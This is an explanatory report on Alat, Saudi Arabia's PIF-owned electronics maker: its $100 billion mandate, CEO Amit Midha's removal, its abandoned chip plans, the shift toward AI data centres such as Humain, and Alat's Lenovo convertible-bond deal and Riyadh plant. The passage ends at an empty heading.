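# Alat, Saudi Arabia's state-owned electronics maker, and its first chief executive, Amit Midha

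## Alat, its mandate and its first chief executive

Alat is a Saudi manufacturing company launched in February 2024 to bring production of electronics and industrial equipment to the kingdom. Its sole owner is the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The name comes from the Arabic word for "machines". Amit Midha, who had run the Asian business of the American computer maker Dell, was its first chief executive and held the post until early 2026.

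### The PIF, Vision 2030 and the reasons for an electronics maker

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is prime minister and in practice rules the country, chairs both the PIF and Alat. The PIF reports assets of more than $900 billion, up from $150 billion in 2015, and says it aims both to transform the Saudi economy and to earn a lasting financial return (PIF, 2026). These aims can conflict, since a factory that earns little may still train engineers and attract suppliers.

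Vision 2030 is the government's programme to transform the economy so that it depends less on oil. The programme is funded largely by oil money, but oil prices were well below the level needed to pay for it, according to The New Arab's *Saudi Arabia appoints new investment minister to bolster Vision 2030 delivery* (2026). Foreign companies have not filled the gap. They invested about $32 billion in the kingdom in 2024, against a target of $100 billion a year by 2030.

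A state-owned company can draw them in by sharing the cost of a new plant. The launch statement, as printed in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Crown Prince Launches 'Alat' to Make Saudi Arabia a Global Hub*, lists the hoped-for gains: skilled jobs, stronger local supply chains and more "local content", the share of Saudi spending that goes to domestic goods and services.

In an interview for *Building a Saudi Arabian Silicon Oasis* (van Zyl, 2024), Brian Rogove, then Alat's co-chief of corporate development, compared Saudi Arabia to Shenzhen and Guangzhou in their early days. Rogove had worked in chip packaging in Asia from the 1990s and remembered when people in those cities were still wondering where to find engineers. Both later became centres of advanced manufacturing, and he saw the same opening for Saudi Arabia. The comparison is loose, because very large, low-wage workforces drew factories to those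 cities, whereas Rogove listed Saudi Arabia's strengths as natural resources, money, and people whom Alat could hire or train.

### The launch and its numbers

The crown prince announced Alat on 1 February 2024. It was meant to create 39,000 direct jobs and add $9.3 billion to non-oil GDP by 2030.

That first statement did not include the $100 billion figure that made Alat famous. The figure came with the public unveiling in Riyadh on 20 February, which *Riyadh unveils $100bn tech hub* (Aguinaldo, 2024) covered. In a press release that day, Alat pledged to invest the whole sum by 2030. Rogove called it "committed capital" from the PIF. In finance, that phrase usually means money an owner has promised to supply as needed, so the $100 billion is best read as the most Alat might spend, not as cash it held.

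Spread over the seven years from 2024 to 2030, Alat's budget comes to about $14 billion a year. The PIF reports that it put $199 billion into new Saudi projects of all kinds between 2021 and 2025, or roughly $40 billion a year, so Alat alone would have taken up about a third of spending at that rate. The budget also works out at more than $2.5 million for each direct job. Chip plants and heavy industry cost a lot per worker, and the jobs figure leaves out suppliers, but this would still be a very expensive way to create employment.

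Alat began with seven business units and 34 product categories, which it set out in the press release that introduced Midha. In May 2024 it added two more units, for electrification and AI infrastructure, and repeated the $100 billion pledge (Alat, 2024).

| Business unit | Products planned |
| --- | --- |
| Smart Devices | Computers, phones, televisions, printers, games consoles |
| Smart Appliances | Vacuum cleaners, washing machines, refrigerators, equipment for hotels and restaurants |
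| Smart Health | Surgical instruments, diabetes and hearing devices, orthopaedic products |
| Smart Buildings | Heating, ventilation and air conditioning; lifts and escalators |
| Advanced Industrials | Construction and mining machinery, electrical equipment, components |
| Next Gen Infrastructure | Robots, network equipment, servers, fibre cables, security cameras |
| Semiconductors | Chips for power, sensing and processing |
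| Electrification (from May 2024) | Equipment for electricity grids, and for gas and hydrogen |
| AI Infrastructure (from May 2024) | Servers, storage and networking equipment for data centres |

A new company could not hope to design all of this itself, and Alat never planned to.

### Manufacturer or fund

Descriptions of Alat differ. The official Vision 2030 website describes it as a company that specialises in manufacturing. The World Economic Forum's membership page, *ALAT*, lists it under institutional investors. Martin (2026), in the Semafor news exclusive *Saudi’s $100 billion electronics fund removes head, drops chip ambitions*, called it a fund.

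Both labels are partly accurate. Alat says its primary goal is to get global companies to set up manufacturing in the kingdom. *Alat reshapes manufacturing for a more sustainable tomorrow* (2024), a Reuters advertisement that Alat paid for and the newsroom had no part in, describes how the work is divided. Alat supplies investment capital and sets up facilities with its partners. Saudi Arabia supplies clean energy, its location and government support. The partners supply the manufacturing expertise.

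Alat's deals have taken at least two forms. In one, Alat invests in an established company, which agrees in return to build in Saudi Arabia. The main example is its $2 billion investment in the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. In another, Alat sets up a joint venture, a company it owns and runs with one or more partners, as it planned to do with the Japanese technology investor SoftBank to make robots. SoftBank was one of four partners at the February 2024 unveiling. The others were Carrier, an American air-conditioning maker; Dahua, a Chinese surveillance equipment maker; and Tahakom, a Saudi surveillance and transport company.

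This arrangement spares Alat the decades it would need to develop its own products. Alat can decide how much to spend but has much less say over when a factory opens, because the partner holds the designs and know-how and could usually build elsewhere.

### Midha's career and his case for Alat

Midha was a natural choice for a company that depends on partnerships. He studied engineering in Indore, India, and industrial engineering at the University of Missouri, and worked for the Indian manufacturer Godrej & Boyce in Mumbai before joining Dell in 1995, according to the biography accompanying the World Economic Forum's *How ‘work from anywhere’ can build the city of the future*. At Dell he held posts in sales, marketing and corporate strategy, and helped expand the company in China. Shanghai gave him its Magnolia Gold Award in 2013, and he sat on advisory bodies for the governments of Chengdu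 and a district of Tianjin. He rose to president for Asia Pacific and Japan, a business worth several billion dollars across more than 40 countries, according to his old Dell profile, *Amit Midha*. He also led Dell's work on digital systems for cities. He spent most of his career selling technology and managing regions, and the biographies don't mention him running a chip plant.

The announcements of Midha's departure from Dell and his appointment at Alat were a year apart. On 6 February 2023, Business Today's *Dell appoints new president for Asia Pacific and Japan market* (2023) reported that he was leaving Dell for opportunities elsewhere. Saudi Gazette's *Amit Midha appointed as global CEO of Alat* (2024) reported his new job on 6 February 2024, and Alat's release said he was joining "from Dell Technologies", suggesting a direct move. Martin reports that the PIF chose him a year before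 the launch, and a speaker biography, MWC Barcelona's *Amit Midha*, dates his arrival at Alat to February 2023. Nick Reynolds, Alat's marketing chief, also told Fast Company Middle East that a special team had spent the past year preparing with outside experts.

So the promises of early 2024 followed a year of planning. They included Midha's statement at the unveiling that Alat would ship its first Saudi-made robot by the end of 2024. After that much planning, it is hard to attribute the deadline to a newcomer's haste.

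His case for Alat rested on four forces that he thought were unsettling manufacturing everywhere: artificial intelligence, sustainability, innovation and the search for more resilient supply chains. Companies would have to rebuild their factories in response, and a country with few old factories could "leapfrog" those with many. Saudi Arabia would run the new plants on solar power, wind and green hydrogen (hydrogen made with renewable electricity), which would help foreign companies cut their emissions. Reynolds similarly said that green buildings and automated logistics are easier to plan before anything has been built on the site.

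The energy part of Midha's case rested on the kingdom's goal of generating half of its electricity from renewable sources by 2030, which was still six years away. He was still making the case in December 2025, when *Saudi advanced manufacturing hub* (Marshad, 2025), published on a Saudi government website, listed the advantages he presented to foreign executives. These included location, supportive policies, a skilled workforce, competitive energy costs and factories designed around AI from the start.

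### The removal

On 8 April 2026 Martin reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the PIF had dismissed Midha earlier in the year. They said the dismissal was part of a wider review of the kingdom's spending. They also said that Alat had laid off some staff and dropped its plans to invest in chip production, but would continue its other electronics projects.

Alat confirmed much less. Its spokesperson told Martin that Muhammad Nasser Aldawood had become acting chief executive and that the company's "operations, partnerships, and strategic direction remain firmly in place". In the statement as Martin quotes it, the company neither confirms nor denies a dismissal and does not mention chips. Midha did not respond to Martin's request for comment.

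People Matters' *Alat appoints Dr. Muhammad Nasser Aldawood as Acting CEO amid leadership reshuffle* instead presents the change as part of an effort to put Saudi executives in charge of national projects. The article gives no source for this and says that no official statement has explained the change. Martin's account is better sourced, but readers cannot judge the positions or motives of the people it relies on.

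Midha's removal fits a wider pattern at PIF-backed companies. *PIF megaproject ends two-year CEO search* (Martin, 2026), a Semafor report of 1 September, lists Alat among seven PIF-backed businesses that had lost their chief executives over two years because they "were viewed as underperforming". The others include the drug maker Lifera, the mining investor Manara Minerals and the developer of NEOM, the giant construction project in the north-west. Because there were so many removals in so short a time, Midha's is weaker evidence about his own performance than an isolated removal would be. Money was also short across PIF's portfolio. *Endgame 2030*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes cancelled contracts worth billions of dollars at NEOM's mountain resort, Trojena, and an almost complete halt to building work on The Line, NEOM's planned linear city.

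Aldawood came from inside the PIF, where he heads industrial and mining investments in its Middle East and North Africa division. He has a doctorate in management science and engineering from Stanford and has worked for Boston Consulting Group and the ride-hailing company Careem. Lenovo has appointed both men to its board. Midha joined on 13 August 2025, while he was running Alat, according to Lenovo's *Appointment of a Non-Executive Director*. Lenovo announced Aldawood's appointment in another filing with the same title.

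He was still acting chief executive on 31 August 2026, when Al-Eqtisadiah published *"لينوفو" تكشف أول حاسوب محمول مصنع في السعودية* (2026), an Arabic report on Lenovo's first Saudi-made laptop. Neither that report nor Martin's of the following day mentions a permanent successor or a new post for Midha. A long wait would not be unusual, since another PIF company, the housing developer ROSHN, went more than two years without a permanent chief executive.

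On 15 April 2026, a week after the news of Midha's dismissal, the PIF published its strategy for 2026 to 2030. The fund described a move from rapid growth to "sustained value creation", with more attention to financial returns, efficient investment and private money. It now sorts its holdings into three portfolios. The Financial Portfolio invests in global markets for profit. The Strategic Portfolio manages large assets that the PIF hopes will become international champions. The Vision Portfolio develops the domestic economy through six groups of industries, including "Advanced Manufacturing & Innovation".

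Manufacturing therefore remained one of the fund's priorities, but the announcement does not mention Alat or renew the $100 billion pledge. Monica Malik, chief economist at Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, had told The New Arab in February that Saudi investment was turning toward "more high-impact and revenue-generating sectors". If she is right, Alat's projects will probably have to show a return sooner than anyone required in 2024.

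### Two views of Alat

Supporters of Alat say it can attract factories that would not otherwise come to Saudi Arabia. Rogove argued that boards everywhere have worried since the pandemic about relying on a single country for supplies, and that a Saudi plant, close to customers in the region and with cheap renewable power, would give them another source. He expected this to complement the Asian hubs rather than compete with them. Neha Singh, co-founder of the market-data company Tracxn, said in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia bets on Alat to power a clean-energy manufacturing boom* that Alat's focus on clean technology "strongly aligns" with the country's sustainable development goals, though that does not establish whether companies will build there. Supporters see the PIF's capital as most important at the beginning, when a foreign manufacturer has no local suppliers and little reason to go first.

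Scepticism about Alat comes mainly from press reports, and most of the critics are unnamed. Martin, who is named, calls Alat's record "mixed" because it signed a series of deals but failed to build the chip industry that was meant to complement them. Critics say Alat announced more than its partners were ready to build, and gave dates it could not control. For example, Arab News reported in October 2025 that Midha had confirmed production would start within weeks (*Alat to begin PC and server production at Riyadh factory this year*, 2025), but Hommadi's *Lenovo set to begin Saudi production in late 2026* (2026) says commercial production at the same plant will begin at the end of 2026. Supporters can reply that a year's delay does not make the factory a failure.

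## Whether Alat could make chips, and its part in Saudi AI computing

Alat's chip plans fared worse than its computer factory. Martin recalls Midha saying at the launch that Alat would invest in semiconductors in 2024 and was already talking to possible partners. No such investment followed, and by April 2026 Alat had reportedly given up on making chips. By then Saudi Arabia was spending heavily on AI data centres, which run on imported chips, and another PIF company was leading that work.

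### The case for Saudi chips

In March 2024 Alat signed an agreement with King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology (KACST), the state research agency. Alat's semiconductor unit would lead the work and make chips in three segments, "power, perception, and processing", according to Arab News' *PIF’s Alat and KACST ink deal to propel Saudi Arabia’s semiconductor industry* (2024). Midha praised KACST's expertise in advanced technology and training, and said Alat would help create a Saudi chip industry. The deal was one of 13 that KACST signed at one conference, and Arab News mentions no budget, site or production date. By June the unit had a president, Ross Jatou, who took part in a chip forum in Riyadh, according to Saudi Press Agency's *Future of Semiconductors Forum 2024* (2024).

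Power chips switch and convert electricity in car chargers, solar equipment and power supplies. "Perception" most likely means sensors, such as those in cameras and radar. Processing chips do calculations, and range from the simple controller in a washing machine to the accelerators that train AI models. Any AI chips would have come under processing, but Arab News' account of the agreement doesn't mention AI chips. AI data centres need power chips because they use so much electricity, but those chips don't do the computing.

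Midha's case is stronger without AI chips. Power chips and many sensors don't require the most advanced production methods, so a newcomer could start there without competing with the leading Taiwanese factories. Alat's own units could also have been customers, since grid equipment needs power chips, robots and security cameras need sensors, and household appliances need simple processors. Talat Zaki Hafiz, a Saudi economist, expected more demand from electric cars, drones and ships, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia makes significant moves in semiconductor sector with strategic investments* (2024). The same article puts Taiwan's share of the world's contract chipmaking capacity at 46%, which gave buyers a reason to want plants elsewhere. Frederic Ozeir, a partner at the consultancy Oliver Wyman, told Arab News that Saudi Arabia could offer reliable energy, clean water, plenty of land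 and government support.

### What a fab needs besides money

A fab is a factory that makes chips. Its machines build up circuits on thin discs of silicon, called wafers, by repeatedly adding material, printing patterns with light and etching parts away. The process can take hundreds of steps, and a small error in any of them can ruin the chips. A new owner therefore needs process technology, a tested sequence of steps and machine settings that established chipmakers spend years refining. Alat had none of its own, so it had to buy into a chipmaker or persuade one to build in Saudi Arabia.

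Saudi Arabia would also have to train or attract specialists, including the process engineers, materials scientists and precision technicians that Ozeir listed. A fab depends on nearby suppliers of very pure gases and chemicals, and on engineers who can repair its machines quickly.

Alat also lacked customers for its chips. Ozeir called Saudi demand for chips "still nascent" and said the industry would need access to foreign markets. Alat's other units might have bought chips eventually, but in 2024 they had no factories running. A fab running at half capacity loses money quickly because its machines cost about the same whether they are busy or idle.

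Martin writes that chip plants typically cost tens of billions of dollars and often need substantial government support. At $20 billion, one plant would have used a fifth of Alat's budget for nine business units. A plant for power chips can cost much less, though it would still need staff, suppliers and buyers. The KACST agreement could help with research and, in time, with staff, but it did not provide a production process or a customer.

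Ozeir suggested that Saudi Arabia start by making chips on wafers, then move into wafer production and design, and later into the most advanced chips and into packaging, which is enclosing and connecting finished chips. Malaysia and several other latecomers started with packaging, which is cheaper and needs less know-how. Alat had some experience in packaging through Rogove, who had worked in it, but the March 2024 announcement was about making chips.

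### Why the talks failed

Martin's unnamed sources said that Alat tried several times to invest in chipmakers and to secure agreements for plants in the kingdom, and failed each time. Alat then reassigned its chip team and began shifting resources meant for chips to the kingdom's data-centre plans. Martin doesn't name the chipmakers, so readers can't check how close Alat came or where those companies built instead.

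The sources blamed competition from other countries. After the pandemic, governments in Asia, Europe and the United States hurried to support their own fabs. A chipmaker that could get public money near its existing engineers and customers had little reason to go to Riyadh for it. Martin adds that lower oil prices had made subsidies harder for Saudi Arabia to afford.

If competition was the main cause, the talks should have gone badly from the start, and the chipmakers that turned Alat down should have built in countries that offered more. If money was the main cause, the talks should have made progress until the spending review, when the Saudi side would have stopped them along with other expensive projects.

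The timing suggests that Alat never got a deal because of competition. Midha's deadline passed at the end of 2024, more than a year before his removal. Low oil prices may already have constrained Alat by then, but in May 2024 it was still publicly promising to spend $100 billion. Tighter budgets better explain why Alat stopped trying, since it gave up on chips during the same review that ended other costly projects.

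Even so, Saudi Arabia kept spending on technology. In January 2026 a single $2.7 billion contract for a 480-megawatt data centre made up nearly 90% of the value of the project contracts awarded, according to EnterpriseAM's *PIF pivots Alat from chip manufacturing to data center buildout*. (A data centre's size is measured by the electrical power it can use.) So the government had the money for a large project, and preferred one it could complete sooner.

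Subsidies alone probably do not explain the failed talks either. With $100 billion on paper, Alat should have been able to match many governments' offers for at least one modest plant. It did not get even one, which suggests that chipmakers were also worried about staff, suppliers and customers. This is a guess, and confirming it would require the names of the companies and the terms Alat offered them.

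EnterpriseAM calls the change "more of a reprioritization than a retreat from industrial policy", because data centres use cheap Saudi energy and are quicker to finance. This is a reasonable defence of the government's choice, but it is less convincing for Alat, whose purpose was to create manufacturing jobs. A data centre needs many builders but relatively few permanent staff, and its most valuable parts come from abroad.

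### Designing chips instead of making them

Saudi Arabia also has a cheaper way into the industry. In June 2024 it launched the National Semiconductor Hub to attract "fabless" companies, which design chips and pay other companies to make them. The hub aims to have 50 companies and more than 25 leading experts by 2030, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Saudi Arabia Boosts Chip Ambitions, Launches Semiconductor Hub*. A venture capital fund of about $266 million supports the hub, and the government offers special residency permits to foreign specialists.

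The fund comes to about $5 million per company, and the whole fund is just over 1% of the price of a $20 billion fab. A design company mainly needs engineers and software, so Saudi Arabia can afford to support dozens, even if many fail. But $5 million is far too little to design a leading AI chip, so the hub is better suited to simpler, specialised products.

Saudi officials wanted local chips partly because the pandemic shortage had exposed how much the world relied on a few countries to make them. Focusing on design would also leave that problem unsolved, because a design company in Riyadh would still have to wait for a foreign fab in the next shortage. The hub could, however, train engineers and create local customers, both of which Alat lacked.

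Progress looked slow in May 2025, when King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) hosted that year's chip forum. The agenda in KAUST's *Future of Semiconductors Forum 2025* (2025) lists six presenters from local start-ups, but gives only KAUST or KACST as the affiliation for four of them. The hub's chairman, Naveed Sherwani, opened the session on the Saudi chip industry. According to the session's description, senior people from Alat would also take part, but the agenda names none. The list of panellists is incomplete, so someone from Alat may have taken part. But Alat had sent its semiconductor president to the previous year's forum, and the lack of a named Alat speaker in 2025 may be an early sign that its chip work was fading.

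### From AI equipment to Humain

Even without a fab, Alat's AI Infrastructure unit could have assembled data-centre equipment from bought chips, along with the computers Alat planned for use inside factories. Midha presented the idea as help for the United States. Arab News reported him as saying that Alat could be "meaningful builders and supporters for US captaincy of building AI infrastructure".

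The unit does not appear to have made anything. The closest project to what it planned is Lenovo's plant in Riyadh, which is designed to make servers as well as computers and phones. Salman Faqeeh, who runs Lenovo's Saudi business, told Hommadi that the plant would make the full range "over time", so servers may not be among its first products.

In May 2025 the PIF launched Humain, which became the central company in Saudi AI. Humain builds data centres, rents out computing power, develops AI models (including Arabic ones) and sells AI applications, according to AMD (2026), the American chipmaker that supplies some of its equipment. The PIF now owns 51% of Humain and the state oil company Aramco owns the other 49%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

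Humain needs American permission to import the most advanced chips. On 19 November 2025 the United States allowed it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided it met strict security and reporting requirements, according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The word "equivalent" suggests that chips from AMD and others count towards the limit. Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). The approval covered less than 6% of that total, though some of the 600,000 are for data centres in the United States and need no export licence.

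### What Humain has running

Humain's plans are much larger than its working data centres. In August 2025 its chief executive, Tareq Amin, expected sites in Riyadh and Dammam to open in the second quarter of 2026, each with up to 100 megawatts at first, according to Reuters' *Saudi's Humain to launch data centers with US chips in early 2026* (2025). A year later, according to Ismail (2026), Humain's new Nvidia-based cloud service had 1.1 megawatts. That would power fewer than 500 chips at the ratio of chips to power in Humain's later plans. Nvidia and Humain had announced in May 2025 that the first phase would have 18,000 chips.

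Middle East AI News reported that the cloud service was already more than 90% in use, and took this to confirm that demand exceeds supply. This is weak evidence, because a few customers could fill a system that small, and one of the first was the Saudi Ministry of Commerce.

Humain's AMD-based system is much larger. AMD announced on 31 August 2026 that the system was working and serving customers, but did not publish its power capacity. Amin said Humain would install 13,000 AMD chips during 2026, according to Middle East AI News. Each chip can draw up to 1.4 kilowatts, so the chips alone could draw about 18 megawatts, and the whole system perhaps 20 to 30. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called the system the company's largest cluster outside the United States for running AI models rather than training them.

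That is an achievement, but smaller than originally planned. AMD (2025) had said its joint venture with Humain and the network equipment maker Cisco would start operating in 2026, with 100 megawatts planned for the first phase. The partners now plan up to 250 megawatts in the next phase and expect the first of it in the second half of 2027.

Humain is also expanding its work with Nvidia by up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips. It plans to start with 14 megawatts in late 2026 and add 70 megawatts of newer equipment by August 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). An unnamed American customer would take 50 megawatts of the second phase, subject to a final agreement. Together, the 27,000 Nvidia chips and 13,000 AMD chips exceed the 35,000 approved in 2025, and the newest Nvidia chips are more powerful than those the approval covered.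 Humain will probably need further American licences if it doesn't already have them.

A much larger campus is under construction at Oxagon, NEOM's industrial zone. Nebius, a Dutch AI cloud company, signed a preliminary agreement in October 2026 to use up to 50 megawatts there, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

| Humain project | Capacity | State in late 2026 | Source |
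| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia-based cloud | 1.1 megawatts (September 2026) | Running; about 35 megawatts planned by mid-2027 | Ismail; Middle East AI News |
| AMD-based system | Perhaps 20–30 megawatts, estimated from the number of chips | Running; Humain expected to install all 13,000 chips during 2026 | Middle East AI News |
| Nvidia expansion | Up to 84 megawatts | Phases planned from late 2026 to August 2027 | EconoTimes |
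| Next phase with AMD and Cisco | Up to 250 megawatts | First capacity expected in the second half of 2027 | AMD |
| NEOM campus | 360 megawatts | Under construction; opening in phases from late 2027 | Arab News |
| Data centre with Elon Musk's xAI | 500 megawatts | Announced in November 2025 | Hancock |

Adding these figures together would probably count some capacity twice. For instance, the Nvidia expansion includes 34 megawatts that seem to be for Humain's own cloud, and they would account for nearly all of that cloud's planned growth.

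Humain's target for 2030 is 3 gigawatts, Arab News reported in November. Middle East AI News put it at 1.9 gigawatts in September. The two systems in operation come to about 1% of the 3-gigawatt target. The United Arab Emirates is planning a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, including 1 gigawatt for a project called Stargate UAE.

American politics could slow all of this. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left in November 2026, some members of Congress again pushed for tighter controls on chip exports. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that agreements between governments underpin Humain's existing deals, and he expected those deals to survive, but new licences are less certain.

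### Where Alat could fit in

Alat could supply Humain. Data centres need servers, cooling systems and electrical equipment, all of which Alat planned to make. Humain's latest financing, $667 million from the state's National Infrastructure Fund, will pay for substations and grid connections as well as chips. Alat's electrification unit would be a more natural supplier than its AI unit, because grid equipment does not depend on American AI chips.

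So far the role is only a possibility. AMD's August announcement does not mention Alat, and Martin does not specify what the resources moved from chips will pay for. Humain has also begun to build its own equipment. Its "AI in a Box", a ready-made system with AMD chips for companies new to AI, is close to what Alat's AI unit was supposed to make. If Humain wants Saudi-made servers from an Alat partner, the obvious source is Lenovo. But Lenovo is Chinese, and American officials have told Saudi Arabia to choose between Chinese and American technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *Saudi Arabia AI fund Alat would divest from China if US asked*.

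### The war and Gulf data centres

Building in the Gulf became harder to justify on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres. Two in the UAE were hit directly, and a nearby strike damaged the third, in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of that size. Kahn (2026) reported that the outages affected banking and payments. Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged given the nature of the physical damage involved", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

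Amazon divides its UAE operation into three zones so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others working. The strikes knocked out two of the three. Separate buildings protect much better against accidents than against an enemy who can attack several sites, so customers who want to be safe may need a copy of their systems outside the Gulf. That raises the cost of using a Saudi data centre, even if its electricity is cheap.

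The war cannot be the reason Alat dropped its chip plans, because the changes at the company came first. It does weaken the argument that data centres were the safer choice, but a fab would have been even more exposed. A cloud company that has prepared can move much of its computing to another country within days, whereas a damaged fab may take months to repair and nobody can move its production quickly.

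Customers have not abandoned Saudi Arabia. Nebius signed its agreement more than seven months after the attacks, and Humain's unnamed American customer was still negotiating in October. But neither deal was final, and most of Humain's money comes from the Saudi state, which has reasons to keep building even if private investors would find it too risky.

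## Lenovo's computer plant and the other promised factories

The Lenovo computer plant in Riyadh is the furthest along of Alat's factory projects. It has made at least one laptop, but in early December 2026 it was unclear whether volume production had begun. The deal behind the plant was also a financial investment, which has so far gone better than the factories.

### What Lenovo and Alat agreed

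Alat and Lenovo signed two agreements on 28 May 2024, which Lenovo described in *Strategic Collaboration with Alat and Proposed Issuance of Convertible Bonds* (2024). In one, Alat agreed to lend Lenovo $2 billion for three years by buying convertible bonds that pay no interest. Alat can exchange the bonds for Lenovo shares at a set price instead of taking the money back.

In the other agreement, Lenovo promised to open a regional headquarters in Riyadh, with a customer centre and a research centre, and to set up a factory in the kingdom. The factory would first make computers and servers for the Middle East and Africa. Any expansion would depend on a commercially viable plan.

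Lenovo said it would use the $2 billion to repay debts and for general corporate purposes, so the money was not meant to pay for the factory. Alat's direct contribution to the plant is the premises, which it agreed to deliver to Lenovo's requirements. Lenovo's subsidiaries run both the plant and the headquarters, so the project is not a joint venture, and Alat has no say as an owner in how many computers the plant makes or when production starts.

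Alat had more influence over Lenovo before it paid out the loan, because it could withhold the money until Lenovo signed two further agreements setting out the Saudi plans in detail. Alat could also waive that condition. The loan also depended on American clearance and approval by Lenovo's shareholders.

Lenovo issued the bonds on 8 January 2025, and they mature on 8 January 2028. Alat can demand early repayment only if Lenovo's shares are delisted or suspended for a long time, if control of Lenovo changes, or if Lenovo defaults. If the factory is late, Alat could not demand early repayment unless the bonds' full terms treat the delay as a default.

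Alat also has the right to nominate one non-executive director of Lenovo, and appears to have used it twice, for Midha and then for Aldawood. A director can ask the board why the Riyadh plant is late, but cannot speed it up with one vote and must act in the interests of Lenovo as a whole.

### What the bonds are worth

The first conversion price was HK$10.42 a share. Lenovo fixed the value of the loan at HK$15,623 million, so the number of shares is a simple division:

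HK$15,623 million ÷ HK$10.42 = 1,499,328,214 shares

These would be new shares, equal to 12.09% of the shares that existed in May 2024, or 10.78% of the total once they are issued.

At maturity Alat will compare the value of those shares with the $2 billion it is owed, and take whichever is worth more.

| Lenovo share price | Value of Alat's shares | Gain over the $2 billion loan |
| --- | --- | --- |
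| HK$8.00 (hypothetical) | $1.5 billion | None; Alat would take repayment |
| HK$10.42 (first conversion price) | $2.0 billion | None |
| HK$12.04 (27 May 2024, the day before signing) | $2.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| HK$24.88 (17 June 2026) | $4.8 billion | $2.8 billion |
| HK$16.25 (19 November 2026) | $3.1 billion | $1.1 billion |

Lenovo's *Proposed Issuance of US$2,000 Million Zero Coupon Convertible Bonds Due 2033* (2026) gives the June price, and Zhang's *联想第二财季营收首破300亿美元，AI服务器储备订单扩大至800亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on Lenovo's results, gives the November price. Alat's paper gain shrank by about 60% in those five months. Alat could not have locked in the June price by converting, because its bonds convert only at maturity, in January 2028, or in April if they are extended.

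The table's 2026 figures are probably a little low. Lenovo's dividends take money out of the company, and Alat, as a lender, gets none of it. To compensate, the terms lower the conversion price after certain payouts, which gives Alat more shares. Lenovo's dividends for the year to March 2026 totalled 42.2 Hong Kong cents a share, according to its *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026).

The conversion price of another Lenovo convertible bond, due in 2029, fell about 8%, from HK$9.42 in May 2024 to HK$8.67 in June 2026. A similar fall would lower Alat's conversion price to about HK$9.60 and give Alat roughly 1.63 billion shares, worth about $3.4 billion at the November price.

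The main cost to Alat is the interest it gave up. At 4.5% a year, the rate Lenovo would owe after a default, $2 billion would earn about $280 million over three years. If Lenovo's shares end below the conversion price, Alat gets its $2 billion back and has in effect paid that interest, plus the cost of the premises, to bring the plant to Riyadh.

In return, Alat got unusually good terms. The conversion price was 13.5% below the previous day's share price, so Alat had a paper gain of about $300 million from the start. Lenovo may have accepted this because its shares had risen quickly in the weeks before, and the conversion price was still 10% above their 30-day average. But in June 2026 Lenovo arranged to sell another $2 billion of interest-free bonds through banks on terms much worse for the investors, with a conversion price 47.5% above the market and no promise of a factory.

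Lenovo reported two quarterly losses in 2026, mainly because of warrants it had issued in 2025 rather than Alat's bonds. The warrants let their holders buy new shares at a set price. When the share price rises, the warrants become more valuable, and Lenovo has to record the increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash. In *FY2026/27 First Quarter Results Announcement* (2026), Lenovo put that loss at $1.69 billion for April to June, compared with $30 million of notional interest on convertible bonds. Lenovo lost $640 million in July to September after a further $1.9 billion charge, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Lenovo Turns a Loss in Fiscal Second Quarter* (2026).

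Zhang reported that Lenovo made a profit of $1.36 billion in that second quarter, excluding the warrants and similar items. Repayment of Alat's loan therefore looks safe even if Lenovo's share price falls much further.

### The plant so far

Construction started with a ceremony at LEAP 2025, a technology conference in Riyadh. In October 2025 Midha expected production within weeks, but Lenovo did not show its first Saudi-made laptop until LEAP 2026, at the end of August. One laptop proves that the plant can assemble a computer, but not that it can make thousands a week with few defects and at a reasonable cost.

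Lenovo executive Faqeeh then said large-scale production of a limited set of products would begin in late 2026, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *«لينوفو» تبدأ الإنتاج واسع النطاق في مصنع الرياض أواخر 2026* (2026). A day later, Al-Eqtisadiah published a more ambitious schedule from Tareq Alangari, who heads Lenovo in the Middle East and Africa. He said production would start in November and all four lines would be in full production in December, making laptops, desktops, Motorola phones and servers.

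Servers would be among the first products on Alangari's schedule, but they could come later in Faqeeh's version. Faqeeh's version seems more likely, because the plant is already about a year behind Midha's date and starting four different lines within two months would be hard.

The plant covers 200,000 square metres, and Lenovo calls it the company's biggest factory outside China. Alangari said it would initially aim to make two million devices a year, which could rise to eight million if demand allows, and would employ more than 1,500 people. That is about 4% of the direct jobs Alat was supposed to create by 2030. If lost interest were the only cost, each job would have cost Alat less than $200,000, far below the $2.5 million per job implied by its whole budget. Including the premises would raise the plant's cost per job.

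Falling PC shipments and parts shortages could slow the plant's growth. Zhang reported that Lenovo shipped 22.4% fewer PCs in July to September 2026 than a year earlier, and that its chief executive, Yang Yuanqing, said shortages of memory and other parts were limiting server deliveries. A new assembly plant would not ease those shortages. Lenovo already has more than 30 factories, and some probably have spare capacity now that there are fewer PCs to build.

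Servers are more promising, because Lenovo's revenue from AI servers more than tripled over the same period. But Riyadh has competition within the company. In its April–June business review, Lenovo highlighted a new North Carolina campus that builds servers for large cloud companies, and did not mention Riyadh.

Riyadh's advantage is being close to its customers. Alangari said it could make devices to order for ministries, companies and schools that buy in bulk, and presented local servers as a matter of digital security for the kingdom. But he expected only about 30% of the output to stay in Saudi Arabia. The plant will therefore depend mostly on exports unless Saudi government orders grow well beyond what Lenovo expects.

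### How much of a laptop is Saudi

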